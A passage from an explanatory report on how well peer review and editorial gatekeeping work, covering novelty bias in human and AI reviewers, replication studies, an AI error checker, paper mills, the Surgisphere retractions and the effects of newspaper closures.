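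To test forecasts of influence properly, researchers would have to record a model's and editors' predictions for new manuscripts, then count citations several years later. By then the model would be obsolete. Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to check its result, could provide an answer sooner for some papers. It would also come closer to testing whether a paper is right, as long as the model made its prediction before the replication results were public.

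## How reviewers treat new ideas

An editor may pass over an unusual paper because it really is unlikely to succeed, but a reviewer who undervalues new ideas rates unusual work lower than its chances justify. To test for this, researchers first need a way to measure how new a piece of work is.

### Measuring novelty

One common measure of novelty uses the journals that a paper cites. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) counts the pairs of journals in each reference list that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counts for more if papers rarely cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. Of about a million articles published in 2001, only 11% contained a new pair.

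*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) used subject keywords instead. A librarian gave each research proposal about 12 keywords from a standard medical vocabulary, and the researchers calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2), so a proposal with six new pairs would score 9%.

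Both measures detect unusual combinations of subjects, so they can miss a new idea within a single subject. A mathematician who solves a famous problem with a new method might cite only mathematics journals and score zero. Another author could score highly by citing one irrelevant paper from a distant field.

A third approach measures how much a text differs from earlier texts, often by comparing embeddings. This can detect differences within a field, but it doesn't distinguish new ideas from new wording. An old idea in new language can look original, and a report that a drug works may be worded almost identically to a report that it doesn't.

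Experts can recognise an original idea however its author phrases it. But they may call an idea new because they haven't read earlier work, and if they also judge the merit of the new work, either judgment may influence the other. None of the four measures shows whether an idea is right or important.

### Grant proposals and journal manuscripts

The best experiment on human reviewers concerns grant proposals. Boudreau and colleagues ran it at an American medical school, where 142 researchers each scored 15 short proposals on hormone-related disease, assigned at random from a pool of 150. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals.

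Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, length, the author's publication record and other factors. But scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth.

The size of the penalty is uncertain, partly because researchers can't assign novelty at random, as they can evaluators. The adjustments also required information available for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 evaluations each.

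Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average, but they thought it more likely that experts misjudge unfamiliar ideas because they apply knowledge that no longer fits. If so, neither hiding authors' names nor averaging more scores would help, because the evaluators would all err in the same direction.

Evidence from journals suggests the opposite. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined peer review data from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, measuring novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. The journals were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even among those that reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about.

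Editors seem to account for much of this. In an earlier working paper, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021) reported that reviewers at the top journal neither favoured nor penalised novelty, while its editors strongly favoured it, even among manuscripts of similar quality. Editors at different journals also responded differently to the same manuscripts' novelty.

Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022). Boudreau and colleagues found the same for grant proposals. More disagreement could have hurt novel work at a journal that accepted only papers all its reviewers liked.

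The two studies can both be right. Evaluators of a proposal have to predict whether an idea will work, whereas reviewers of a manuscript can see results. A penalty on only the most radical work could also disappear in an average across 49 journals. Teplitskiy told the University of Michigan that journals favour novel research that is well situated in the existing literature, which leaves open how they treat ideas that fit no literature. Some authors may never submit such work, and review files don't include unsubmitted papers.

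### Where novel papers end up

Wang and colleagues studied published papers and concluded that novel work does face obstacles. Papers that scored in the top 1% of their field for novelty appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than the journals that published comparable papers with no new pairs of cited journals.

The highly novel papers were also riskier and slower to gain recognition. They were less likely than conventional papers to be among the most cited 1% in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onward. Over 14 years, their odds of reaching the top 1% were 40% higher. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.4%, so the great majority of highly novel papers still never reach the top 1%. The extra recognition came from other fields, not necessarily from the papers' own.

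This delay makes citation counts an even worse test of gatekeepers, because an editor who chose novel papers would look wrong for several years. It also gives editors who want to raise their journal's impact factor a reason to avoid such papers, since the impact factor depends on citations to recent papers.

The 18% gap is weaker evidence of bias, because published papers don't record where they were first submitted. Even if every journal slightly favoured novel manuscripts, the gap could still appear if researchers expected their novel work to be rejected and mostly avoided the leading journal.

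| | Conventional manuscripts | Novel manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the leading journal | 600 | 200 |
| Accepted there | 60 (10%) | 24 (12%) |
| Sent to a lesser journal | 400 | 800 |
| Accepted there | 180 (45%) | 400 (50%) |
| Share of published papers that are in the leading journal | 25% | 6% |

In this invented example, novel papers end up in the less prestigious journal even though both journals prefer them. So Wang and colleagues could have described their data correctly, and so could Teplitskiy and colleagues.

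Journals may also take longer to handle more novel papers. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes evidence of this from about 700,000 publications. The extra months could reflect resistance to new ideas, or reviewers could need more time to check unfamiliar work and ask for more revisions.

### Famous rejections

Many people have heard of celebrated papers that journals rejected, and so believe that reviewers resist new ideas. Joshua Gans and George Shepherd collected such stories from leading economists in *How Are the Mighty Fallen* (1994). The best known concerns George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", which explains how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. Two journals rejected it as trivial, and a third because its reviewers thought it too general to be true. A fourth published it in 1970, and Akerlof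 later shared a Nobel Prize for this line of work.

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Juan Miguel Campanario, 2009) collects similar accounts from scientists. But journals also reject work for reasons other than resistance to new ideas. In 1937 *Nature* rejected Hans Krebs's letter on the citric acid cycle, a central process by which cells obtain energy, because the journal already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks.

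These stories prove that gatekeepers sometimes reject excellent work. They cannot show how often, because nobody collects the novel papers that journals accepted at once, or the rejected ones that turned out to be wrong. They also don't show that reviewers rejected these papers for their novelty, since a journal that rejects nearly everything can turn down most future classics even if its reviewers ignore novelty. Akerlof's reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with his paper, which looks as much like inconsistent reviewing as like a shared prejudice.

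### Ignoring novelty and believing in it too easily

AI reviewers could give novelty too little weight, so that an original paper with minor flaws loses to a polished but routine one. They could also accept authors' claims of novelty too readily, which lets old ideas through as new. A reviewer can make both mistakes by calling every paper novel and then basing the score on something else.

There is some evidence of the first failure. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Hyungyu Shin and colleagues, 2025) compared what language models and human experts focus on when they review papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, compared with the experts, the models in that study emphasised technical validity and overlooked novelty. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI comments, novelty was also one of the main concerns that people raised and the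 AI systems missed.

Liu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Diogo Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not. This suggests that novelty had little effect on GPT-4o's selections, rather than counting against proposals. The sample was small and GPT-4o is an old model. Also, if the same people rated the proposals' novelty and made the funding decisions, their ratings and decisions would tend to match.

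The second failure varies from system to system. In *PRISM* (2026), Loc, Viet and colleagues compared human reviews with those of five specialised AI reviewers on 600 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used a language model to extract each statement about novelty and classify its stance. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of these statements. The AI reviewer SEA did so in 83%, which Loc and colleagues saw as a tendency to agree with authors. Another, DeepReview, did so in only 41% and called the work not novel in 21%.

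SEA also had the best-supported novelty claims when Loc and colleagues checked them against earlier papers, but the check favours enthusiastic reviewers like SEA. A claim that an idea is new passes if the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it is old needs a particular earlier paper to support it. The search often missed relevant work, recovering only 34% of the papers that reviewers cited.

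The percentages are also rough. When researchers audited the extraction, only 42% of the novelty claims were valid, mostly because the language model had picked up statements that weren't about novelty. None of the five systems represents the best general models of late 2026, so the study is better evidence that AI reviewers differ than that AI as a whole is too generous.

### Writing for a predictable reviewer

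Even a small flaw in an AI reviewer could change what researchers study if they learn to anticipate it. This would start with many researchers facing similar reviewers, and AI reviews are more alike than human reviews.

In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026), the academic Cornel Nesseler describes two reviews of a paper he was guest-editing. He had chosen both reviewers for their knowledge of theory, but their reports concentrated on statistical methods and gave conflicting advice about them. Both reports ended by asking for more on ethics, although the manuscript already had a paragraph on it. Nesseler suspected that AI had written much of both reports but could not confirm it.

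Next, authors would adjust their papers to suit the reviewer. This has worked in a simulation. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 papers by people, had AI write papers on the same topics, and gave both sets to a reviewing system based on GPT-5.5. Papers that scored poorly generally scored higher after being revised in line with the AI's comments. Some of this was real improvement, particularly in the weaker papers.

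More worryingly, the AI reviewer gave higher scores to the AI-written papers, whose experimental results were predicted rather than taken from real experiments. Human judges did not share this preference. The AI also kept giving low scores to human-written papers on subjects such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions, though human judges considered those papers valuable. An author who needed a high score would learn to avoid such subjects.

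AI reviewers may not generally prefer AI writing. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, which found that differences in quality explained why AI reviews seemed to favor AI papers. But fully AI-generated reviews were worse at distinguishing good papers from bad ones, which could reward low-effort work, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

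The later steps come from a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, which divides authors into those who write mainly to get accepted and those who explore uncertain questions. Reviewers, whether human or AI, either check papers carefully or rely on shortcuts such as polish, familiarity or an automated score. In the model, authors and reviewers gradually move to whichever practice rewards them more.

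In the main example, acceptance is worth 1, an acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce, and an exploratory one costs 0.2. The table shows the chance of acceptance minus the cost.

| | Careful reviewing | Reviewing by shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

If *y* is the share of reviews that rely on shortcuts, an acceptance-oriented paper brings 0.35 + 0.2*y* on average and an exploratory one 0.45 − 0.2*y*, which are equal when *y* is 0.25. Because acceptance-oriented papers take less work to write, authors start to abandon exploration when only a quarter of reviews rely on shortcuts.

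Under the model's assumptions, acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload. In this example, shortcuts become worthwhile for reviewers once more than half of authors write such papers. The outcome depends on where the field starts. If 60% of authors and 30% of reviewers have already changed, both shares grow until nearly everyone has. If both shares start below their thresholds, they shrink and careful reviewing survives.

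Publication figures would not show the difference, because the field accepts 65% of papers in both outcomes. Liu and colleagues assign a value of 1 to an accepted exploratory paper and 0.6 to an acceptance-oriented one, so the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. This loss comes directly from the assumed values. If acceptance-oriented papers were assigned a value of 1.2, the value per submission would instead rise to 0.78.

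Nobody has yet observed the full loop. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, which is a lot of work for reviewers, but the count doesn't show that AI caused the workload or that the workload made reviewers less careful. The closest evidence of narrowing is Qian and colleagues' study of American grant proposals, which Liu and colleagues cite. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were less distinctive in meaning, and at one of the two agencies they were also more likely to win funding. This is only an association, and AI may make proposals more alike by helping to write them, without any author trying to please a reviewer.

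The model doesn't measure narrowing either, because it has two types of research and does not count the topics or methods that authors pursue. A field would narrow only if acceptance-oriented authors converged on similar work. This is plausible if they all consult the same AI reviewer before submitting, but less likely if reviewers differ as much as SEA and DeepReview do.

The loop also breaks if reviewers don't turn to shortcuts as their workload grows. AI could help by reducing the work that careful checking takes. The best models already check clinical trials for errors more thoroughly than most people do, so not all AI reviewing is a shortcut. It is much less clear how well they can judge whether an idea is new and worth pursuing.

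### Searching more widely, with no rival to protect

Defenders of AI review can point out that a model can search far more literature than a person has time to. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts a paper's main claims, searches for earlier work in several phrasings, and compares the claims with the full text of the closest matches. In one example it retrieved 2,328 results and reduced them to 73 distinct papers for comparison. Each judgement comes with quotations that a human reviewer can check.

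The developers ran the system on more than 500 ICLR submissions and report that it can find closely related papers that authors may have overlooked. This preliminary analysis doesn't establish how often the system is right. But the approach suits the problem of believing too readily that work is new, since a single earlier paper can disprove an author's claim. In the comparison of five AI reviewers, only DeepReview searched the literature. It was also the most sceptical about novelty, but one system is too few to show that searching was the reason.

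Searching for earlier work is less useful to a reviewer that ignores novelty. Even if the search finds no earlier version of an idea, the reviewer still has to judge how much that should count in the paper's favour, and whether a promising idea deserves publication before the evidence is complete.

A second advantage is that an AI reviewer has no career to protect, while a human expert might want to keep a competitor's theory out of print. How much this would help depends on how often rivalry affects reviews. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals in their own specialities. However, scores fell gradually as proposals got closer to the evaluator's field, with no sharp drop for the closest work and no extra penalty for proposals that were both close and novel. The researchers concluded that experts were noticing more faults, not defending their interests.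 But the evaluators did not know who had written the proposals, so rivalry may matter more where reviewers can recognise a competitor.

If the problem is instead that experts judge unfamiliar ideas by familiar standards, a language model may have the same weakness, because it also learned from existing work. AI could then usefully give editors a separate report on what is new in a paper, as Boudreau and colleagues suggested doing with simpler novelty statistics. At the top journal that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, the editors were the ones who favoured novelty, so AI reviewers that overlook it might do limited harm there. They would do more harm at a conference that accepted papers by average AI score.

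## What got past editors, and what happened without them

Experiments with planted errors and duplicate committees show how reviewers behave when tested. Published work shows what gets past them in practice, but not how well they filter, because the quality of published work also depends on the quality of submissions. If half of a journal's papers are wrong but 90% of its submissions were, its gatekeepers accept sound work at nine times the rate of flawed work. Researchers can learn more by comparing manuscripts before and after review, or by studying publishing without gatekeepers.

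### Findings that did not replicate

The largest recent check on published research is SCORE, a programme carried out by 865 researchers and funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and 291 co-authors tried to replicate 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, testing the same questions with data the original studies had not used.

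Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, to 0.10 in the replications, which accounts for about 1%. Small samples in the replications don't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

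A failed replication does not prove the original study wrong. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama to provoke a political reaction. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and either choice might change the result. The replication success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reports that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle a claim. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Many of the original papers may therefore have been right that an effect existed but wrong about its size.

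A preference for significant results could produce this pattern even if every reviewer were careful. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each study 100 people. A result counts as significant only if the observed correlation is about 0.20 or more, which happens in roughly one study in six. A journal that publishes only those studies will report effects at least twice as large as the real one, even if no author makes a mistake. In 200 of the SCORE papers, about 90% of the claims were statistically significant. Authors who never submit null results may be as responsible for this as editors who reject them.

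SCORE also included two checks that need no new data. The Center for Open Science summarises them in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Tested the same question on other data | 49% of 164 papers replicated |
| Reproducibility | Repeated the same analysis on the same data | 74% of 143 papers matched approximately, 54% precisely |
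| Robustness | Tried other reasonable analyses on the same data | 74% of reanalyses of 100 papers reached the same conclusion |

Reviewers could in principle make the second and third checks before publication, but only if they had the data. In a sample of 600 papers, data were available for 24%. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers could be reproduced at least approximately.

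Journals have tightened their rules since 2018, but newer papers still contain many errors. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 reports by teams that tried to reproduce results from 64 articles published in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the results when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. They found a coding or reporting error in about 63% of cases, and in about a quarter of all cases the problem could have affected the estimates or their interpretation.

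Some of the problems were visible to anyone who compared the article with public records. Of the 50 reports on preregistered work, 42 found a departure from the original plan, and in 17 of those cases the article disclosed none of the changes. All eleven AI systems in Litvak's test missed this kind of omission. A reviewer, human or AI, can catch it only by checking the manuscript against the plan.

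Experts can often tell which findings are unlikely to replicate. In the SCORE programme, a group using structured discussion correctly forecast 76% of replication outcomes, and a group using a prediction market correctly forecast 78%. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Journals may therefore be publishing some weak findings that a panel would have doubted if an editor had asked whether they would replicate. Three automated methods did not predict replication consistently, but this is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026, because the programme began in 2019 and its automated methods included markets populated by bots.

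### Counting errors with an AI checker

Replication takes years and hundreds of people. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used AI for the narrower job of finding objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers. One copy of GPT-5 listed wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and a second removed the ones it classified as false alarms. Both had instructions to ignore matters of opinion such as novelty.

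The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *TMLR*. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them and an average of 4.7 per paper.

| Venue | Earliest papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 flagged mistakes per paper (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| *TMLR* | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

Most of the mistakes were minor, such as text that gives 500 steps where a table gives 1,000, but some were more serious. In a 2020 ICLR paper, one invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

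Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker had labelled 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. The false alarms often came from unusual notation or from faulty PDF conversion, which might drop a square root sign. Bianchi and colleagues had built the checker themselves, which weakens the precision figure. They also chose only papers in which it had flagged something potentially substantive, so its precision on other papers could differ.

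The checker also misses errors. It caught 60% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five of their own papers. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted mistakes, not real ones.

The rise over time is harder to interpret. Papers have grown longer, partly because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file, but flagged mistakes also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Bianchi and colleagues did not measure precision separately for each year, so more false alarms could explain part of the rise. Even if the rise is real, reviewers may not have become worse. Submissions to ICLR grew about nineteenfold between 2018 and 2026, and if authors now hurry more and make more mistakes, reviewers who catch the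 same share will let more through.

The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper. It proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. About one flag in six was wrong, so a person still has to check the list, but this is much less work than searching for the mistakes. Human reviewers had approved every paper in the sample, so AI already adds something to conference review for this part of error-catching.

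### Organised fraud

Reviewers usually assume that the authors did the research they describe. Paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced and often fabricated papers, exploit this assumption. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for traces of paper mills in the published record, starting with *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article.

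They singled out 45 editors, mostly because the journal later retracted, or readers criticised on the website PubPeer, far more of the articles these editors had accepted than chance would explain. The 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. This implies that the journal retracted about 6% of the articles these editors accepted and less than 0.2% of everyone else's.

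Part of the gap comes from how these editors were picked, since retractions were one of the criteria. But 25 of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted, and one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to each other. A more observant reviewer or a better AI tool would not help in such a case, because the editor makes the decision, and an editor who is cooperating with the authors can ignore a reviewer's advice or a tool's output. Richardson and colleagues found the pattern by comparing thousands of decisions, which no reviewer of a single manuscript can do.

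Some journals no longer really selected what they published. A journal about HIV/AIDS care carried an article on roasting hazelnuts, and a business called ARDA listed 188 journals in which it could arrange publication. Many universities use the Scopus database to decide which publications count. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, but only 0.5% of all the journals it covered. ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and added new ones.

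Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubles every 15 years. At those rates, suspected fakes would multiply by 16 in six years, while the literature would grow by about a third. Investigators have become better at finding fakes, so part of this growth may be fraud that used to go unnoticed.

Journals are slow to correct the record. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, which implies that the studies did not take place as described. Journals had retracted only 34% of these articles. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications reported by readers on PubPeer found that only 21.5% had been corrected, although some of the reports may have been wrong. When publishers do act, they often retract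 in bulk. They issued more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, over 8,000 of them from Hindawi, a branch of the publisher Wiley. In one of these notices, *Retracted* (2023), the publisher regrets that its "usual quality checks did not identify these issues before publication".

### Surgisphere: data that nobody checked

Highly selective journals can also publish data that nobody has verified. In May 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* each published a study of Covid-19 patients based on records from the company Surgisphere. The *Lancet* study covered 96,032 patients in hospitals on six continents. It linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to about 30% more deaths, according to the open letter *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). According to ACTA, an Australian clinical trials alliance, the World Health Organization,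 the UK and France paused recruitment to trials of hydroxychloroquine, and France changed its treatment advice.

The open letter, written by the Oxford statistician James Watson, appeared six days after the *Lancet* study. Watson and his co-signatories objected that the study had not adjusted properly for other differences between the patients, named none of the hospitals, and shared neither data nor code. They also compared its figures with public statistics. The BMJ reported that the study contained more hospital deaths from Australia than the whole country had recorded in the same period. CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* explains that the data also implied that hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated 25% of all Covid-19 cases in Africa and seen 40% of the deaths.

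The authors first published a correction, which moved one hospital from Australasia to Asia and left the findings unchanged. They then arranged for independent reviewers to examine the database, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, citing agreements with its clients. Two weeks after the paper appeared, three of its four authors withdrew it because they could no longer vouch for the data (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). The fourth author was Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai. According to NewsClick's *Top Medical Journals Retract Research Papers on COVID-19 After Controversy Over Data*, the NEJM study was retracted at the same time, with a notice acknowledging that not all of its authors had had access to the raw data.

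Four outside experts and a statistical reviewer read the NEJM's paper during peer review, but none of them saw the raw data, according to Medical Brief's *Grave medical journal failures force peer review rethink*. A journal spokesperson said the reviewers and editors had asked about the source and validity of the data. The editors then accepted the authors' answers without consulting a specialist in such databases. *The Lancet* disclosed less about its review.

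Elizabeth Loder, head of research at *The BMJ*, told Wise (2020, *Data transparency*) that reviewers and editors can hardly be expected to detect carefully orchestrated fabrication. This is fair about the raw data. But the Australian total was in the paper and the official count was public, so a reviewer could have noticed the contradiction without seeing any patient records. An AI reviewer that looks up figures could do the same, but like the human reviewers, it couldn't prove that the hospitals' records existed.

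The case offers some support for Heesen and Bright, because open criticism exposed within days what review before publication had missed. Health authorities might also have been slower to interrupt trials over an online posting that no famous journal had certified. However, Loder attributed the speed of the criticism to the great interest in the subject, and few papers get so much attention. Checks after publication can correct a paper, but they can't recover the time the trials lost. The Lancet Group later announced changes to several stages of its publication process, according to The Hospitalist.

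### What newspapers got wrong

Newspapers have no equivalent of replication, but the people who appear in a story often know whether it is accurate. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people who had been sources for 14 American newspapers. They found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories they appeared in, one of the highest rates in 70 years of such research.

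This figure includes matters of judgement, such as whether a story exaggerated or left out something important, and a source may call an unwelcome story inaccurate. Still, sources are well placed to spot a wrong job title or a misquotation, which a copy editor is unlikely to notice unless it contradicts something else in the story or a reference work. Much of what Maier counted would therefore have got past even a fully staffed copy desk.

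In a later study, *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources identified factual errors. A count of published corrections would therefore greatly understate how often these newspapers made errors.

More serious errors can pass because editors share their sources' beliefs. On May 26, 2004, the *New York Times* published an editors' note, *The Times and Iraq*, about its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction before and shortly after the American invasion. The editors wrote that several stories had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and that editors who should have pressed reporters to be more sceptical had perhaps been too eager for scoops.

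The note shows how selection can make an error worse. The paper tended to print alarming claims prominently, and sometimes put articles that cast doubt on them far inside. In September 2002, for example, the lead story reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for a bomb. Five days later, the paper reported that some American intelligence experts doubted this, but only deep in an article on page A13.

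It also shows how a rule requiring several sources can fail. American officials often confirmed what the exiles had told reporters, but some of those officials had relied on the exiles too. A source who only repeats another adds no more assurance than a second reviewer who makes the same errors as the first. Goldman's case for the conventional media rests partly on this rule, but the rule works only when editors find out where each source got the information. An AI fact-checker that counts matching reports could make the same mistake.

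### What changes between manuscript and publication

Comparing a manuscript with its published version comes closer to measuring what editors and reviewers contribute. In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (1994), Steven Goodman and colleagues made this comparison for 111 research papers that the journal had accepted. Outside experts rated either the original manuscript or the edited version on 34 aspects of quality, using a five-point scale.

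Scores improved on 33 of the 34 items, but usually not by much, with the average rising 0.23 points from 3.5. The largest gains were in how authors discussed the limits of their studies, how far they generalised, and whether they reported the uncertainty of their estimates. Manuscripts that started in the lower half improved two to three times as much as those in the upper half. The experts rated how well each paper reported its research, so the study doesn't show how many false findings review removed.

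Preprints, which authors post online before a journal has accepted them, make larger comparisons possible. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (2020), Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues checked whether papers reported the details a reader needs, such as how the researchers chose their sample size. Journal articles reported about 5 percentage points more of these details than unrelated preprints did. The difference was almost identical between preprints and the published versions of the same papers.

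Liam Brierley and colleagues' *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022) compared preprints from the first months of the pandemic with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers on Covid-19 and 7.2% of other papers. Most of these changes did not alter the main message.

These studies can understate what peer review accomplishes, because authors know that reviewers will read their work. If a researcher adds a control group because a reviewer would ask for one, the preprint already contains the improvement, so the comparison doesn't count it as an effect of review. Zuckerman and Merton called this "control by anticipation". If it worked perfectly, reviewers would have nothing left to change. Some preprints may also have already been reviewed and rejected by another journal.

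All three studies also leave out unpublished papers, so they measure how much review improves papers but not which ones it stops. A small average can also hide a few important corrections. If review removes a dangerous error from one medical paper in 50 and barely changes the other 49, the average difference will be close to zero, though patients may benefit a great deal.

Reviewers aren't responsible for all the improvements, though. Authors notice their own mistakes, colleagues comment on preprints, and copy editors enforce reporting rules. A fairer test would randomly assign manuscripts to either review or a delay without review, then have experts assess both groups. Even that wouldn't measure how expecting review changes the way authors write, unless they knew before they started whether anyone would review their work.

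### Journals that barely looked

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested whether journals that promise peer review provide it. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science*, he wrote a fake paper claiming that a substance from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. He varied the lichen, the substance and the type of cancer, and sent 304 versions to open-access journals that charge authors a fee.

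The flaws were meant to be obvious to any competent reviewer. A graph that supposedly showed a stronger effect at higher doses showed the same effect at every dose. The untreated cells were also not exposed to the alcohol used to dissolve the drug, so the alcohol could have caused the difference.

| Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 157 |
| Rejected | 98 |
| No decision by the time Bohannon wrote | 49 |
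| All | 304 |

About 60% of the final decisions came without any sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, about 70% accepted it, and some reviewers looked only at layout and language. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the scientific flaws, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. AI could cheaply supply the missing reviews, but they would make no difference to an editor who takes the fee whatever the report contains.

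The results do not show that free access makes a journal careless, because Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals for comparison and deliberately included publishers that a librarian had listed as suspect. Some open-access journals did well, including *PLOS ONE*, which rejected the paper after raising concerns about its ethics and scientific quality. But more than half of the journals that reached a decision accepted it, so readers who took "peer-reviewed" as a guarantee would have been misled by those journals.

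### When a town loses its newspaper

When a local newspaper closes, its community loses a gatekeeper for news, so closures may offer some evidence of what happens without editors. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy compared American local governments' borrowing costs before and after a newspaper closed, using similar places that had kept their newspapers as a control. Borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which they estimated at about $650,000 for an average bond issue.

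Gao and colleagues argue that lenders charged more because nobody was watching the government as closely, which raised the risk of waste. Consistent with this, government wages and deficits rose after newspapers closed. They concluded from several further comparisons that declining local economies, which could both close newspapers and worry lenders, did not account for the result.

Other studies find effects on local accountability. The *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007. In *Do Newspapers Matter?*, Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido (2013) found that fewer people then ran for local office in the Kentucky suburbs where the *Post* had been the main paper, and incumbents became more likely to win. A single closure is weak evidence, but Jonas Heese and colleagues (2022) studied many closures in *When the local newspaper leaves town* and found that companies' local facilities then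 broke more rules and incurred larger penalties.

These studies mostly measure the loss of reporting. When a paper closes, the town loses both the reporter who attended council meetings and the editor who checked the story, but the loss of the reporter matters more to a lender worried about waste. Better filtering can't replace that reporting. An AI system could judge every post about the council correctly and still miss the waste if nobody had gone through the accounts, unless someone also gave it the records and asked it to investigate them.

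Newspapers that cut their copy desks but keep their reporters offer a better test of what editing does. Researchers could survey the people named in such a newspaper's stories, as Maier did, before and after the cut, and compare how many errors those people report. Another survey after the newspaper introduced an AI copy editor would show how much of the lost checking the software had restored.

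## Blind comparisons of human and AI reviews

Detection rates leave out much of what a review contains, such as advice on framing an argument. To judge whole reviews, researchers can show someone a human review and an AI review of the same paper, ideally without saying who wrote which. AI reviews won nearly every pair in one 2026 comparison, but human reviews did better in another that year.

### Paid experts against Claude

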